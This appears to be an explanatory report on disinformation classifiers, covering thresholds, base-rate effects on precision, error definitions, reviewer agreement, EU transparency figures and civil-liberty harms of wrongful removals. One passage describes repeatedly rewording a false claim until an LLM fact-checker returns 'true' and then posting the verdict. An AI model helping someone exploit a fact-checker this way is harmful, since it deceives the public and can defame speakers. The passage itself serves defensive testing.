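# Human review of disinformation classifiers when errors harm civil liberties or diplomatic relations

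## Disinformation classifiers and the decisions that follow from them

A disinformation classifier is software that scores how likely a post, video or account is to belong to a category of deceptive material. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive; the same content spread without that intent is misinformation. Social media companies use classifiers to enforce their rules on far more posts than their staff could read, and governments, international bodies and private investigators use them to search for foreign influence operations.

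Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, so institutions have people check part of the output. A false positive can silence a lawful speaker or support an accusation against a government that did nothing, and a false negative can let a disinformation operation continue. A reviewer's ability to correct either error depends on what the score measures and on when the review happens between the score and the action.

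### From a post to a score to a decision

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that engineers train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled. The software converts each example into numbers that represent which words occur and how often, patterns in the pixels, and when an account posts and whom it repeats. Training adjusts the weight on each number until the output agrees with the human labels as often as possible. For a new post, the software computes the same kinds of numbers, applies the weights and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier of this kind therefore scores a post by how closely it resembles examples that people labelled as disinformation, without checking the facts.

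A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 belong to the category. Many scores are not calibrated, and a reviewer who reads 0.8 as "80% likely" may then be badly misled.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the institution acts on an item or sends it to a person. Suppose a platform removes every post that scores above 0.95, sends posts between 0.60 and 0.95 to a moderator and leaves the rest alone. It would send a post scoring 0.94 to a moderator but remove one scoring 0.96, even though the scores are almost the same. Ideally, the middle range matches what specialists call the review band, the scores at which human review has fewer drawbacks than automatically acting on an item or leaving it alone.

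Platforms can use separate software to classify posts and to decide what to do with them. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule and another system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A company can therefore make enforcement stricter or more lenient without retraining the classifier. Social Media Today reported that Meta did roughly this in 2025, when it dropped most demotions and began to require greater confidence before acting.

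### Four detection targets

"Disinformation" covers at least four things that a classifier might score: a false claim, faked or altered media, a group of coordinated accounts, and a link to a foreign state. Many platforms have since separated these using the division in François (2019), *Actors, Behaviors, Content*. Actors are the people or organisations behind a campaign, including any link to a foreign state. Behaviour is the set of techniques they use to make the campaign look bigger than it is, including coordinated accounts. Content is the material itself, including false claims and faked or altered media. Carnegie Endowment (2020) added degree and effect, and Alexandre Alaphilippe proposed a D for distribution, as Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation* notes.

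Software is best at detecting false claims that are repeated. Once a person has judged a post false, matching tools can find millions of copies of it, but small changes cause these tools to make mistakes. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline in three versions: the original, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar at the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A system that matches too loosely removes the true version along with the false ones, and one that matches too strictly misses the screenshot. New claims are even harder to classify, particularly where the facts are changing or experts disagree.

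According to Lange and Lechterman's *Combating disinformation with AI*, detectors for faked media may look for abnormal features of a subject's physiology, look for technical traces of editing, or use neural networks to separate authentic from inauthentic material. These methods examine how someone made a video, which doesn't settle whether it deceives anybody. A satirist may use the same tools as a propagandist, and a genuine clip with a false caption would pass such a test.

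Coordination is visible in what accounts do together, and the posts themselves may be true. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had used fake accounts and misrepresented themselves. The company said expressly that it had acted on behaviour and not on content. (Later analysis of the same network did find hate speech and doctored images of politicians in wheelchairs, François notes.)

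Linking an account to a state is the hardest conclusion to draw from a classifier's score. In *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information*, a RAND Europe study for the UK Ministry of Defence, Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on Twitter accounts from the debate around the 2016 US election. The troll accounts came from a public dataset of handles already tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation in Saint Petersburg. Using features of the attitude a text expresses, the model told trolls from authentic users with 87% accuracy. When it also had to separate left from right, accuracy fell to 71%. The model detects accounts that write like known trolls. The trolls had imitated the most divisive language on each side, so the real Americans most at risk of being wrongly flagged are presumably those who write that way sincerely. Attribution,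 the finding that a named state or organisation is behind an operation, requires evidence of who controls the accounts, which writing style alone cannot provide.

Officials can establish that a claim is false years before anyone confirms who spread it. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread a hoax about a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, using videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon established that the accident had not happened. It became clear only later that the accounts were coordinated, and according to François, the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency had run them. Someone reviewing a flag in the first week could have confidently judged the claim false but would have had no basis for naming Russia.

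### What can follow from a flag

The mildest response is a label, which the platform attaches, though fact-checkers or users may write the text. Under Community Notes, which Meta now uses in the United States, volunteers write notes, and a note appears only if contributors from opposing political sides agree on it. Meta began testing the system in sixteen Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). A note does not reduce a post's reach (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Labels can still do some damage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook automatically labelled every post that mentioned vaccines, and Lange and Lechterman object that this cast doubt on posts with nothing questionable in them.

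Reduced distribution, or demotion, means that the platform's ranking software shows a post lower down or to fewer people. In the extreme case, only someone with the link or a very specific search will find it. The software generally demotes posts without human involvement, sometimes when a post only might break a rule and nobody has reviewed it yet.

Platforms can also remove posts or suspend accounts. Suspension goes further than removal because it also blocks anything else the account would have posted, including lawful speech. Platforms automate removal much more for some categories of content than for others. In the last quarter of 2022, fully automated tools made 99% of Pinterest's deactivations for spam and 3% of those for self-harm, according to figures cited by Ofcom. Meta makes most of its removals automatically, often before anyone has seen the post, according to its *How technology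 detects violations* (2023).

Governments can refer content to a platform and ask it to act. The platform then decides whether the content breaks its own rules or local law. Meta publishes breakdowns of such demands from EU member states by country and alleged violation. In some countries, the law leaves the platform little discretion, so a referral works more like an order. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that a few countries oblige the company to restrict content automatically and at scale. Meta counted over 27 million restrictions under local law in the second half of 2025, across all kinds of content.

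Public attribution can come from a platform or a government. In 2025 Meta attributed the long-running operation "Endless Mayfly" to Iran's International Union of Virtual Media (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). A company's attribution has no legal force, but it does lead to headlines that name a country.

Only governments and bodies such as the EU can impose sanctions. According to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026), the EU listed 30 individuals and two entities on 16 November 2026. One entity was listed for cyber-attacks and the rest for foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for deceptive, coordinated influence activity by foreign actors. FIMI is defined by behaviour, so the content need not be false. The list included the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, and 24 people who worked for it. The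 Council said that the Russian Presidential Administration funds, directs and supervises the company's projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group*. Those listed face an asset freeze and a travel ban, and nobody in the EU may make funds available to them. A classifier may help start the inquiry that leads to such a listing, but the listing is a legal act of the Council.

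More severe responses to disinformation are not reliably more effective. Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) found good evidence that labels make people less likely to believe and share false content, at least when the labels are large and assertive, but little evidence that sanctions or indictments have achieved strategic deterrence.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

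Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 10 million posts, of which 10,000 are disinformation, a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 90% of the disinformation and 1% of the legitimate posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate posts | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier flagged 99,900 legitimate posts (false positives) and missed 1,000 pieces of disinformation (false negatives). Recall is the share of disinformation that the classifier flagged, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were disinformation, here 9,000 out of 108,900, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve flagged posts were legitimate.

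This classifier gives the right answer for 99% of posts, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Most of the classifier's flags are wrong because there are 999 legitimate posts for every piece of disinformation, so the 1% of legitimate posts it flags outnumber the 90% of disinformation it catches. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the share of legitimate posts flagged would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

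Real base rates can be lower than the one in the example. Marcellino and colleagues identified 775 troll accounts among 1.9 million authentic ones, about one in 2,450. Assuming their 87% figure applies equally to both groups, classifying every account would catch about 674 trolls and wrongly flag about 247,000 authentic accounts, a precision below 0.3%.

The same classifier is more precise when its target is more common. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. At that base rate, the classifier in the worked example, with 90% recall and 1% false flags, would have a precision of about 83%. Precision measured for one target, country or month is therefore a poor guide to precision for another.

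Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover all the company's content rules together, so they do not isolate disinformation, and they count only content that Meta acted on, which is a narrower group than everything a classifier flagged. The denominator also matters. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported the same mistakes both as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in every 1,000 posts produced. All of these calculations also depend on someone being able to say which posts really are disinformation, which is often disputed.

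### Where a person can stand

With prior review, a person decides before the action takes effect. This gives the best protection to someone who has done nothing wrong, but it is slow. In the worked example, a moderator who spent one minute on each flag would need 1,815 hours to review them all. Platforms therefore sort the queue. Ofcom reports that Meta ranks items by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm could be. In the meantime, the post may stay up, either with its normal reach or with reduced reach. If its reach is reduced, the review happens before removal but after demotion, so an institution that promises prior review should specify which action it means. A user's complaint does not guarantee that a person will look at the post either. Meta says that where its technology can analyse the content, the technology decides whether to act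 without human review.

Staff can also let the software act alone on each post while they monitor error rates and complaints, and adjust it or switch it off when something goes wrong. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes this kind of continuous monitoring for the newer AI systems the company is phasing in. The arrangement scales well, but it protects people only after somebody notices a problem. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms for what the company called a very brief period, and those removals had already happened by the time it ended.

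In an appeal, a person reviews a decision after it has taken effect. Meta says people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts as AI takes over more enforcement. Appeals bring in facts the classifier didn't have, such as the speaker's explanation. However, only users who know they were affected and choose to complain get this review, and a user whose post is ranked lower may never find out. Appeals are also better at correcting false positives than false negatives, because users don't appeal when their posts aren't flagged. Some platforms do let the person who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up.

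The last position is the sampled audit, in which people re-examine a random selection of past decisions to estimate how often the system errs. Like an appeal, an audit takes place after the decision, but it doesn't require a complaint. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how staff label a sample of the content the company acted on as truly violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third breaks ties. This kind of sample can reveal false positives but not false negatives, because it doesn't include the posts that were missed. To find false negatives, auditors have to sample posts that nobody flagged. In the worked example, only about one in 9,900 of those posts is disinformation, so an auditor who read 10,000 at random should expect to find about one miss.

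## What counts as an error and how error rates are measured

An auditor who re-examines a flag has to know whether the post should have been flagged. That depends on what the classifier is meant to detect, because flagging the same post can be correct for one target and a false positive for another.

### Errors for each target

| Target | False positive | False negative | Evidence that settles it |
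|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | A flag on a claim that the evidence supports or leaves open | No flag on a claim that the evidence contradicts | Records, data and witnesses |
| Faked or altered media | A flag on an authentic recording | No flag on a fabricated or deceptively altered one | The original file and its editing history |
| Coordinated accounts | A flag on people who act independently or organise openly | No flag on accounts whose operators hide that they work together | Ownership, shared devices, messages between operators |
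| Link to a foreign state | A flag on an account that the state neither controls nor directs | No flag on an account that it does control or direct | Proof of who pays, instructs or runs the account |

Evidence about a claim can change. Suppose a platform flags a claim in March because all the available data contradict it, and new data in June support it. The flag was right in March, but leaving it in place after the new data appear is an error. Anyone reporting an error rate for false claims therefore needs to give the date as of which the claims were judged.

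Disinformation is distinguished from misinformation by the intent to deceive, which the text of a post rarely shows. If someone shares a false cure because they believe in it, a classifier for false claims is right to flag the post. But if the platform reports that flag as a finding of disinformation, it makes an error, because the person never intended to deceive anyone.

Officials sometimes dispute accurate claims. For example, a health ministry may deny a nurse's accurate post that her hospital has run out of beds. Flagging the post is a false positive, but an auditor who uses the ministry's statement as the reference answer will record the flag as correct, and the error will not appear in the statistics.

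Satire is often literally false, but its author expects readers to get the joke, so flagging it as disinformation is a false positive. Meta lists "Satire" separately from "False" and "Altered" in its ratings for fact-checkers. If someone crops a satirical headline and posts it as news, the same words become a false claim, and software that applies the same rating to both versions will be wrong about one of them.

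A citizen who sincerely repeats a foreign state's line may be making a false claim, and flagging the claim as false could be correct. Flagging her for coordination or a link to the state would be a false positive, however closely her wording matches the state's. People whom an operation uses without their knowledge are harder to classify. Meta reported in 2025 that Russian operations had used unwitting freelance social media managers in Africa. It also revised its rules to help authentic pages and groups stay online when an operation has targeted, managed or co-opted them. A page run by such a freelancer may serve a Russian operation, but saying that the freelancer works for Russia could be misleading. A reviewer should record which of these two claims the evidence supports.

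A genuine video that a detector judges fake is a false positive even if the caption is untrue, because the caption needs a separate test. If an institution records only one verdict for the whole post, its statistics will count the removal of a misleading post as a success, even though the post was removed for the wrong reason. The error will recur when someone posts the same footage with an accurate caption.

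### Misreadings and badly drawn categories

A classifier misreads an item when a careful person applying the same rule would have decided differently, for example because the classifier missed sarcasm or confused two people with the same name. A category is badly drawn when the careful person would agree with the flag, but the rule covers speech that the institution had no good reason to act against. For example, the flag on the nurse's post would be accurate under a rule against "claims that contradict the health ministry".

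These problems need different remedies. Engineers can reduce misreadings with better training data, and reviewers can catch some of the rest. Neither helps with a bad category, because reviewers apply the same rule as the software, so someone with authority over the rule has to change it.

Published error rates generally cover only misreadings. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, defines the "ground truth" for such figures as the platform's own rules and policies. A platform can therefore improve its precision just by widening a rule. In the earlier example of 10 million posts, precision was about 8%. If the platform broadened its definition of disinformation so that 50,000 of the 99,900 wrongly flagged posts now broke the rule, precision would rise to about 54%. Neither the software nor the posts would have changed. (Recall might fall, depending on how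 many unflagged posts the new rule also covered.)

Measured rates can change when reviewers apply the same written rule differently. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta measured a rise in the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. Prevalence is the share of content, usually of viewed content, that breaks the rules. Meta attributed most of the rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how staff labelled the samples. Someone who saw only the chart would probably have concluded that users were breaking the rules more often.

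### Agreement between reviewers

For most posts, the only available reference answer is the judgement of another person, or of several who agree. Agreement shows that reviewers understand a rule in the same way, but they can still all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken official statement or bad translation. When fact-checkers consult each other's articles, their agreement is also weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

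Agreement can also look higher than it is when the category is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 posts and each mark 10 as disinformation, but only five of those posts are the same. They agree on 990 posts, or 99%, but each marked only half of the posts that the other called disinformation. Two people who each marked 10 posts at random would agree on about 98%.

A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

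kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A claim that reviewers "agree 99% of the time" therefore means almost nothing without the base rate.

Even a low error rate among auditors can make a good classifier appear to miss most disinformation. In the 10-million-post example, recall was 90%. Suppose the auditors recognise all 10,000 pieces of disinformation but also mislabel 1% of the legitimate posts, or 99,900, as disinformation. If their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier will have flagged about 999 of those posts. The auditors then count 109,900 pieces of disinformation, of which the classifier flagged 9,999, and report a recall of about 9%. Measuring recall for something rare requires labels that are considerably more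 than 99% accurate.

The measured error rate will be too low if the reviewers and the classifier make the same mistakes. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that the company's technology learns from reviewers' decisions and that reviewers also check its accuracy. If reviewers consistently misunderstand a dialect, the classifier will learn the misunderstanding and reviewers will mark the resulting errors as correct. Reviewers from outside the original team, or people who know the community, are more likely to notice these errors.

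### Language models as judges of claims

Companies have started to use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, for decisions that older classifiers or people used to make. Meta says that in one test, the latest models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing software and human reviewers did, but it gave no error rates. Impersonation is easier to verify than most disputed claims because one can usually find out which account belongs to the celebrity.

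Language models can also give different answers to the same question, or to slightly different wordings of it, so testing each claim only once may miss some errors. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, describe how someone could exploit this by entering a false claim, such as that an earthquake was man-made, and rewording it until the system returns "true". They then post the claim with the verdict as an endorsement.

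A low error rate provides little protection against this. If the system wrongly returns "true" for 2% of wordings and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since similar wordings tend to get similar answers, but the attacker can also learn from each failure. If the public can query a fact-checking tool, its operator should test it with repeated rewordings of the same false claim as well as with a list of different claims.

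Yajima and colleagues also consider the opposite mistake, in which the tool wrongly judges someone's statement false and a user publishes the result, which can defame the speaker.

### Complaints as a measure of accuracy

Having people label samples is expensive, so platforms also use figures that their systems already produce, such as counts of removals, complaints and successful appeals. Davy calls these operational metrics and contrasts them with evaluation metrics such as precision and recall, which require a person to judge whether each decision was right.

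He illustrates the difference with Meta's enforcement against nudity. In late 2024 the company acted on 66.6 million items, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that at least some of the increase came from wrongful removals. The figures don't show how many removals were wrongful, since people who lose a post often don't appeal, and some groups appeal much more than others.

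Meta used reversals as its indicator of accuracy in its EU report for the first half of 2025. Its "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated removals that it had reversed by the end of July, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. If only half of all wrongful removals were reversed, the real error rate would be about 8%. Meta acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", and calls the rate only approximately indicative.

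For unpaid content on Facebook, the overturn rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. The software may work worse in some languages, but Italian speakers might also complain more than Slovenian speakers, or the mix of content might differ. All 24 language rates are above the combined rate of 4.1%, so the combined rate must include many decisions outside these categories. It would give a user in Italy a much too favourable impression.

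Before launching a new tool, Meta has it record what it would have done to current posts without acting, and reviewers check the results. If the number of complaints or their success rate looks abnormal after launch, staff may have people label a sample of the tool's decisions. Monitoring complaints works well for detecting a fault that suddenly affects millions of users, but a steady error that affects people who rarely complain would not make either figure look abnormal.

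### The first harmonised EU figures

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, now requires large platforms to publish accuracy figures in a common format. The first reports in that format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The platforms reported all the figures below except those in the last column, which are calculated from the other three columns.

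| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
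| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of items, they determine how many of those items broke the rules:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The numerator is the share of items that the software got wrong. The bracket is the number of errors per violating item, counting both missed violations and wrongful flags. Rounding makes some results rough, particularly for LinkedIn and Pinterest, but it can't explain the gap between 1% and 96%, so the platforms evidently measured very different things.

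In YouTube's figures for user content, as in the 10-million-post example, high accuracy means little because violations are rare. The figures imply that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules. The software caught about 16 of these, missed the rest and wrongly flagged about three legitimate items. Its accuracy was still about 98.92%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. These figures cover only automated tools, and people may find violations in other ways, so they don't show that YouTube left nearly all violations online. They also need particular caution because, as Trujillo and colleagues note, YouTube entered ranges where the template asked for averages.

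Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 has the same cause. Its software missed almost half of the violations, but violations were such a small part of the total that the misses didn't change the rounded figure.

TikTok's precision of 97.6% is less impressive than it looks. If about 96% of the items in a set break the rules, software that flags every item will have a precision of about 96%, only slightly below TikTok's. A set like that can't resemble everything users upload, and probably consists mostly of material TikTok had already picked out as suspicious.

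TikTok's recall of 0.938 seems to have a similar origin. Social Media Today reported TikTok's statement that automated systems had acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. TikTok can only count violations it knows about, so if the recall comes from that figure, it measures the share of known violations that the software handled alone. It leaves out undetected violations, which are the ones that matter for judging whether an influence operation is still running.

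Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy would be at least about 0.89, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have calculated the averages in different ways.

Error rates are also hard to compare by language. The template calls for separate figures in all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied them. LinkedIn covered 22 languages (though Trujillo and colleagues contradict this elsewhere, saying it reported by country), and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it could hide a tool's poor performance in one of them.

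It isn't clear which decisions count as automated. Alongside the periodic reports, platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of automation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the same day that the user posted. The totals in the reports and the database also differ. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content under its terms of service, while the database contains 0.17 million.

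The platforms may still correct some of this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which introduced the template, allows them to publish revised reports if they find errors or change their methods.

### Who decides what was correct

Almost all of these figures depend on the company's own judgement. Meta has its own reviewers assess its software against its own policies. Outsiders can't repeat this assessment with the EU database because its records don't link to the posts concerned. Trujillo and colleagues could check whether the platforms' reports were complete and consistent, but not whether any particular removal was justified.

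Measured error rates also depend heavily on which decisions are counted. Meta began publishing direct estimates of its precision with its figures for the third quarter of 2025, although Davy writes that it publishes none. Those figures put global precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The EU figures for the half-year that includes that quarter are 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. Both sets may be right, since the global figures cover all removals and the EU figures cover automated moderation. On Instagram, the share of wrong decisions could be as high as 13% by the global measure and is 3% by the EU measure.

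Bluesky, a smaller social network, publishes a log of its moderation labels, so anyone can match the labels to the posts and check them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025 and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In the random sample, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had, which gives a recall of 0.222.

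The researchers labelled the posts themselves, so their judgement replaces the platform's. If they were somewhat stricter than Bluesky's rules intend, the measured recall would fall sharply, for the reason shown in the 10-million-post example. The recall estimate also depends on how many of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, which was presumably a small number. Even so, this is better evidence than a company's figure for itself, because another team could label the same posts and compare the results.

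### Missing figures for disinformation

None of the accuracy figures above is for disinformation alone. The EU reports and Meta's global precision figure combine results across all of a platform's rules. Singh and colleagues studied labels for harms such as sexual content, threats and intolerance. Facebook could be excellent or very poor at judging false claims and still report 96%, because disinformation could be a small part of the total. Spam alone accounted for 10.9 million of the 23.8 million pieces of ordinary content that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

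Meta reports that in the same six months, Facebook demoted about 9 million posts in the EU under the heading "Fact-Checked Misinformation", 78% of them automatically. Meta's measure of accuracy, the overturn rate, excludes these demotions because it counts only removals. Users complained about roughly 208,000 of the demotions, and Meta lifted 4.5% of those. That could mean the flags were mostly right, or that the people handling complaints rarely questioned the fact-checkers' original rating.

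The published figures also don't separate the four targets. To show how well it detects disinformation, a platform would have to draw a sample for each target, including posts and accounts that nobody flagged, and have it labeled by people who can obtain the relevant evidence. Checking whether a claim is false might take a fact-checker a day, but investigating a possible link to a foreign state could take months, and in many cases investigators would never reach an answer that could serve as the reference.

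## Civil-liberty costs of a wrong decision

An error rate gives every wrong flag the same weight, whether it put a label on a joke for an hour or closed a campaigner's account in the week before a vote. To decide where human review is worth its cost and delay, an institution also has to know how a wrong flag harms people and how much of that harm it could repair.

### What people lose

If software removes or hides a lawful post, the platform can restore it but can't recover the readers who would have seen it in the meantime. The speaker has a claim to reach those readers even if the post was mistaken, since freedom of expression covers more than true statements.

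Removing a post also harms the people who would have read it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it, and a single removal can affect thousands of readers. They can't appeal, because they don't know what they missed. Silkie Carlo (2026), director of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, gives the example of Facebook's ban on adverts for face masks in a witness statement to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry. Facebook publicised the ban in March 2020 and presented it as protection against scams and misleading medical claims. By June, the UK government required passengers to wear masks on public transport.

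Some people post less after seeing other people's posts removed. If they can't tell what is allowed, they avoid anything that might be removed, and they may drop a subject altogether. This self-censorship is hard to measure because no one can count posts that were never written. Privately restoring a user's post does little to reduce self-censorship, since the people who saw the post disappear may never learn that it was restored.

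A wrong entry in a government file can harm someone even if none of their content is removed. In October 2021 the British broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer shared an article about vaccinating schoolchildren and objected to it. The Rapid Response Unit, a media-monitoring team in the Cabinet Office, described her as a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report that went to 64 UK officials and to counter-terrorism officials in the United States. She had taken the vaccine and regularly spoke about its benefits on her show. According to Carlo, she found the entry only by requesting her personal data, and after she instructed lawyers the government apologised and accepted that the description was "inaccurate and not impartial". The government could correct its own copy, but it had no way to undo the impression other recipients had already formed.

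Suspension can also take away someone's income. A baker who gets her orders through Instagram loses them while her account is suspended. Reinstatement may bring back her followers, and compensation, if paid, could cover the missed sales, but customers who found another baker may not return.

These losses fall more heavily on some groups. Software tends to make more mistakes in languages and dialects that were rare in its training data. Dissenters are at risk wherever reviewers judge claims against official statements. LBC's *Government unit which monitored lockdown critics 'endorsed' by Covid Inquiry* reports that the Covid-19 Inquiry acknowledged that some people injured by vaccines, and some bereaved people, "felt stigmatised and ignored" when platforms labelled their accounts of their experiences as misinformation. Correcting such errors one at a time doesn't fix their shared cause. Someone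 has to notice that cause and change the software or the rule.

### Corrections that come too late

The value of correcting a wrong decision depends on how quickly people lose interest in the post. Suppose a post receives half its eventual views in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. If a platform hides the post for its first 24 hours and then restores it to where a day-old post would appear in the feed, the post will lose about 94% of its views, even though the platform will record the appeal as successful.

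Delays in reversing a wrongful removal do more harm during elections, because public interest in a post ends on a fixed date. Suppose a campaigner posts on Tuesday that a candidate voted to close the local hospital. The claim is true, but software removes it, and a moderator restores it on Friday, the day after the election. By then the post can no longer influence anyone's choice, so the removal was in effect permanent.

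Delay in removing false voting information also harms civil liberties. If a post giving a false polling date stays fully visible for 24 hours while awaiting review, it will have reached about 94% of its audience before anyone removes it. An institution that requires review before action in election week therefore needs reviewers who can answer within an hour or two.

### The three-part test

Human-rights law allows a government to restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests. Versions of these tests appear in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

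The first is legality, which means the restriction must rest on a law precise enough for people to foresee how it will apply to them. The lawyer Graham Smith, in SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), stresses that a restriction that fails this threshold violates the right, however worthy its purpose. But he also quotes the British judge Lord Sumption, who held that general principles are enough if people can apply them predictably.

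The second requirement is a legitimate aim. The European Convention lists the permitted aims, which include national security, public safety, the protection of health, and the reputation and rights of others. The list does not include stopping falsehood or protecting a government from criticism. A government that acts against a false claim must therefore show that doing so serves a listed aim, for example because people who believe the claim are likely to poison themselves.

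The third is necessity and proportionality. The restriction must answer a pressing need and go no further than that need requires, and its benefit must justify what people lose by it. Smith argues that even a few false positives can make an interference disproportionate, and that nobody can judge proportionality until someone says how many false positives are acceptable.

Smith was criticising proposals that Ofcom published in 2025 for detecting fraud and some other illegal content. They would let each company choose its own balance between precision and recall, and decide what share of the flagged items people should review. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on users' expression could vary significantly between services, but considered the interference proportionate, given the safeguards and the severity of the harms. Smith replies that users then can't foresee what will happen to their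 posts. His objection is probably stronger for disinformation, which is harder to define than fraud. A user can read a platform's rule against false health claims, but can't see that the software removes anything scoring above 0.95 or predict what score a post will get.

These three tests bind governments. They don't directly bind a private company that enforces its own rules, although Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews some of the company's decisions, applies them to its cases. The tests apply more directly if a law requires a company to act. It is less clear how far they apply if a government only asks it to.

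### Restraint before publication

Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone can hear it. In *Yıldırım v Turkey*, where the authorities had blocked all of Google Sites to reach one website, the European Court of Human Rights said that the dangers of prior restraint call for "the most careful scrutiny", partly because even a short delay may destroy the value of news. The court did not forbid prior restraint altogether. Similarly, in *Poland v Parliament and Council*, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in practice required filters on uploads, on the understanding that the filters must be able to distinguish lawful from unlawful material. Smith treats any legal duty to detect and filter posts proactively as a kind of prior restraint.

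Prior review usually protects speech because the post stays up until someone has looked at it, but it becomes a prior restraint if the platform withholds the post in the meantime. In 2025, Ofcom proposed keeping possibly illegal content out of recommendation feeds until moderators had found it lawful. Even if the company chose to have a person make that decision, a lawful post could lose most of its audience while waiting for review.

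### A label, a demotion and a removal

A label is the easiest of the three to justify, because the post is published and stays up, and readers can judge both it and the label. The platform still needs a rule that users can understand and some reason to think that readers would be harmed without the label. A wrong label mainly damages the speaker's reputation, and removing it later doesn't inform the people who have already seen it. A wrong label is more serious if a government attaches it. In November 2020, the UK health department tweeted that a Daily Mail article on lockdown modelling was "misleading". Carlo says that the officials' emails identified no inaccuracy in the article, and that the department had already deleted the tweet when the newspaper published a piece accusing it of censorship.

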